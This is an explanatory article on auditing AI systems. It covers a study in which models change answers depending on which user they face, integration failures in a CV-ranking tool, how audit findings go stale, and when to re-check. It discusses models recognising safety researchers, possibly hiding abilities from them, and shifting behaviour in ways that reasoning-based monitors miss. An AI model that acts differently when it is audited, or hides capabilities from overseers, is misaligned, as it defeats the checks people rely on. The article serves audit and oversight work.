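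The effects were much larger for some individuals. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. When the user was Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of the AI industry, it was 14 points more likely to treat them as suspicious. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 users but had the five largest overall effects. In a follow-up with 24 models from six families, Askell's identity lowered the confidence of 22, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

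Zhong and colleagues chose their tasks after a pilot study and did not scale up several that had shown no effect, most of which had clearer right answers. Leaving these out may have made the results overstate how widely models respond to the user. The study also mostly measured what models said about themselves or about other answers, not how well they performed important work.

A shift of one or two points would rarely change an auditor's conclusion, but a shift of seven could if the result were close to a pass mark. The greater concern is that a future model could recognise safety researchers and hide a dangerous ability from them. The study did not find a model doing this, but it did show that many models can already recognise the researchers.

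Auditors can run the same test under several identities, including an ordinary customer's, and report any difference. When testing the ranking tool, the auditor could submit her CVs through a real employer's account instead of one in her firm's name. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it can't detect that it is being audited. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that random samples of real use would not reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need both samples of real use and deliberate tests, because ordinary customers will rarely make dangerous requests, such as asking for help with a biological weapon.

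### Why safe parts can make an unsafe system

Suppose the auditor finds that the ranking tool wrongly rejects 5% of suitable candidates. She then tests the human reviewers on CVs without scores, and they miss one suitable candidate in ten. If the reviewers catch the tool's mistakes at the same rate, the whole system loses very few people:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%

But in their daily work the reviewers see the tool's low score, in red, above each CV. If they reject nine in ten of the suitable candidates the tool marked down because of that score, the system loses 4.5%, nine times as many. The auditor tested both parts correctly, but she could have found this problem only by testing them together.

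Software components can fail together in a similar way. The rented language model might start writing dates in a new format, which the ranking model would then read as gaps in employment. Each model would still pass its own tests.

Aircraft makers have long had to audit how components work together. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, looked for similar audits of AI. They screened 4,259 documents and found only 58 about audits that dealt with integration. Those audits covered connections between the components of one system, between a system and its surroundings (such as reviewers), and between two or more AI systems.

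Of the 58 documents, 38 proposed or outlined an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Forty assessed technical performance, often of the model alone. Only six checked whether the parts were compatible, five checked completeness (for instance, whether the data covered every category the model needed), and four checked whether someone had clear authority over the system's decisions.

Davis and colleagues searched in November 2024, mainly in academic databases, so they will have missed newer work and most private audits. Their counts show that researchers had published little on the subject, but they don't measure how often companies test whole systems.

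Limited access is part of the reason. Only 15 of the documents discussed involving outside suppliers, and the CV company's auditor cannot find out what changed in the rented language model without the supplier's help. Davis and colleagues argue that trade secrets are a poor excuse for refusing access, because medical device makers have them too and still give full access to regulators in a joint international audit programme.

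### How a finding expires

An auditor's finding about a whole system applies only while the system's parts and use stay much the same.

| What changes | Example at the CV company | What the auditor can no longer rely on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The supplier updates the language model | The impact ratios from the old version |
| Data | Employers start to attract many more applicants from abroad | The accuracy figure, if few of the test CVs were foreign |
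| Prompts | An engineer rewrites the instruction for summarising career breaks | The test for bias against parents |
| Tools | The system gains the ability to look up candidates online | The privacy and security tests |
| Use | An employer uses the tool to decide whom to dismiss | Almost everything |

Not all of these changes would count as a "substantial modification" under the EU AI Act, so the company might have no legal duty to repeat its assessment even though an important finding had expired.

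In frontier AI, findings can expire within months. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists five dates in 2025 for assessments of new OpenAI models alone. METR's report on four companies gives an "assessment window" of 16 February to 16 March 2026, so readers know which month its conclusions describe. The CV company's auditor could be more specific by listing the model versions, prompts, tools and kinds of job that her findings cover.

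### When to check again

Audits at fixed intervals are easy to plan, and a company cannot avoid one by claiming that nothing has changed. But findings can go out of date between audits. Belo, an Argentine financial start-up, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted service for more than 60 accounts. If Belo had passed an annual audit a week earlier, the report would have remained valid for another 51 weeks even though it described a system that no longer worked. With quarterly retests, the next check would still have been about 12 weeks away.

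Another option is to reassess a system whenever it changes, but this works only if someone notices the change and takes it seriously. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed and killed 346 people. Davis and colleagues cite analyses that found that an update to the control software had gone into service without adequate review, and that pilots had not learned to deal with the errors it could cause. This happened even though integration audits are compulsory in aviation. The CV company might not hear about an update to its rented model.

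Continuous monitoring can catch unannounced changes, but only if they affect something the company is watching. Suppose a developer had tried to detect when models changed their behaviour for particular users by searching the models' written reasoning for mentions of the user. In the follow-up by Zhong and colleagues, an older model, GLM-4.6, mentioned the user in 64% of its reasoning, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%. The problem would have appeared to the developer to be almost gone, although the newer models' behaviour still changed.

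The CV company could use monitoring to decide when to reassess. For example, it could store 500 randomly chosen CVs, run them through the whole system every night, and alert the compliance officer if any score changes. If an update affects one CV in 200, the chance that the stored set includes at least one of them is:

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

If the update affects only one CV in 5,000, the chance falls to about 10%. Running the same CVs again the next night would not help, so the company should regularly replace some of them. It would also need to add CVs from small groups of candidates, whom a random sample could easily miss.

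An alert would show the compliance officer that the scores had changed, but not whether they had become less fair. She would still have to repeat the bias tests, and someone would need the authority to suspend the tool until she had finished. The annual auditor could then review the past year's alerts and how the company responded to each one.
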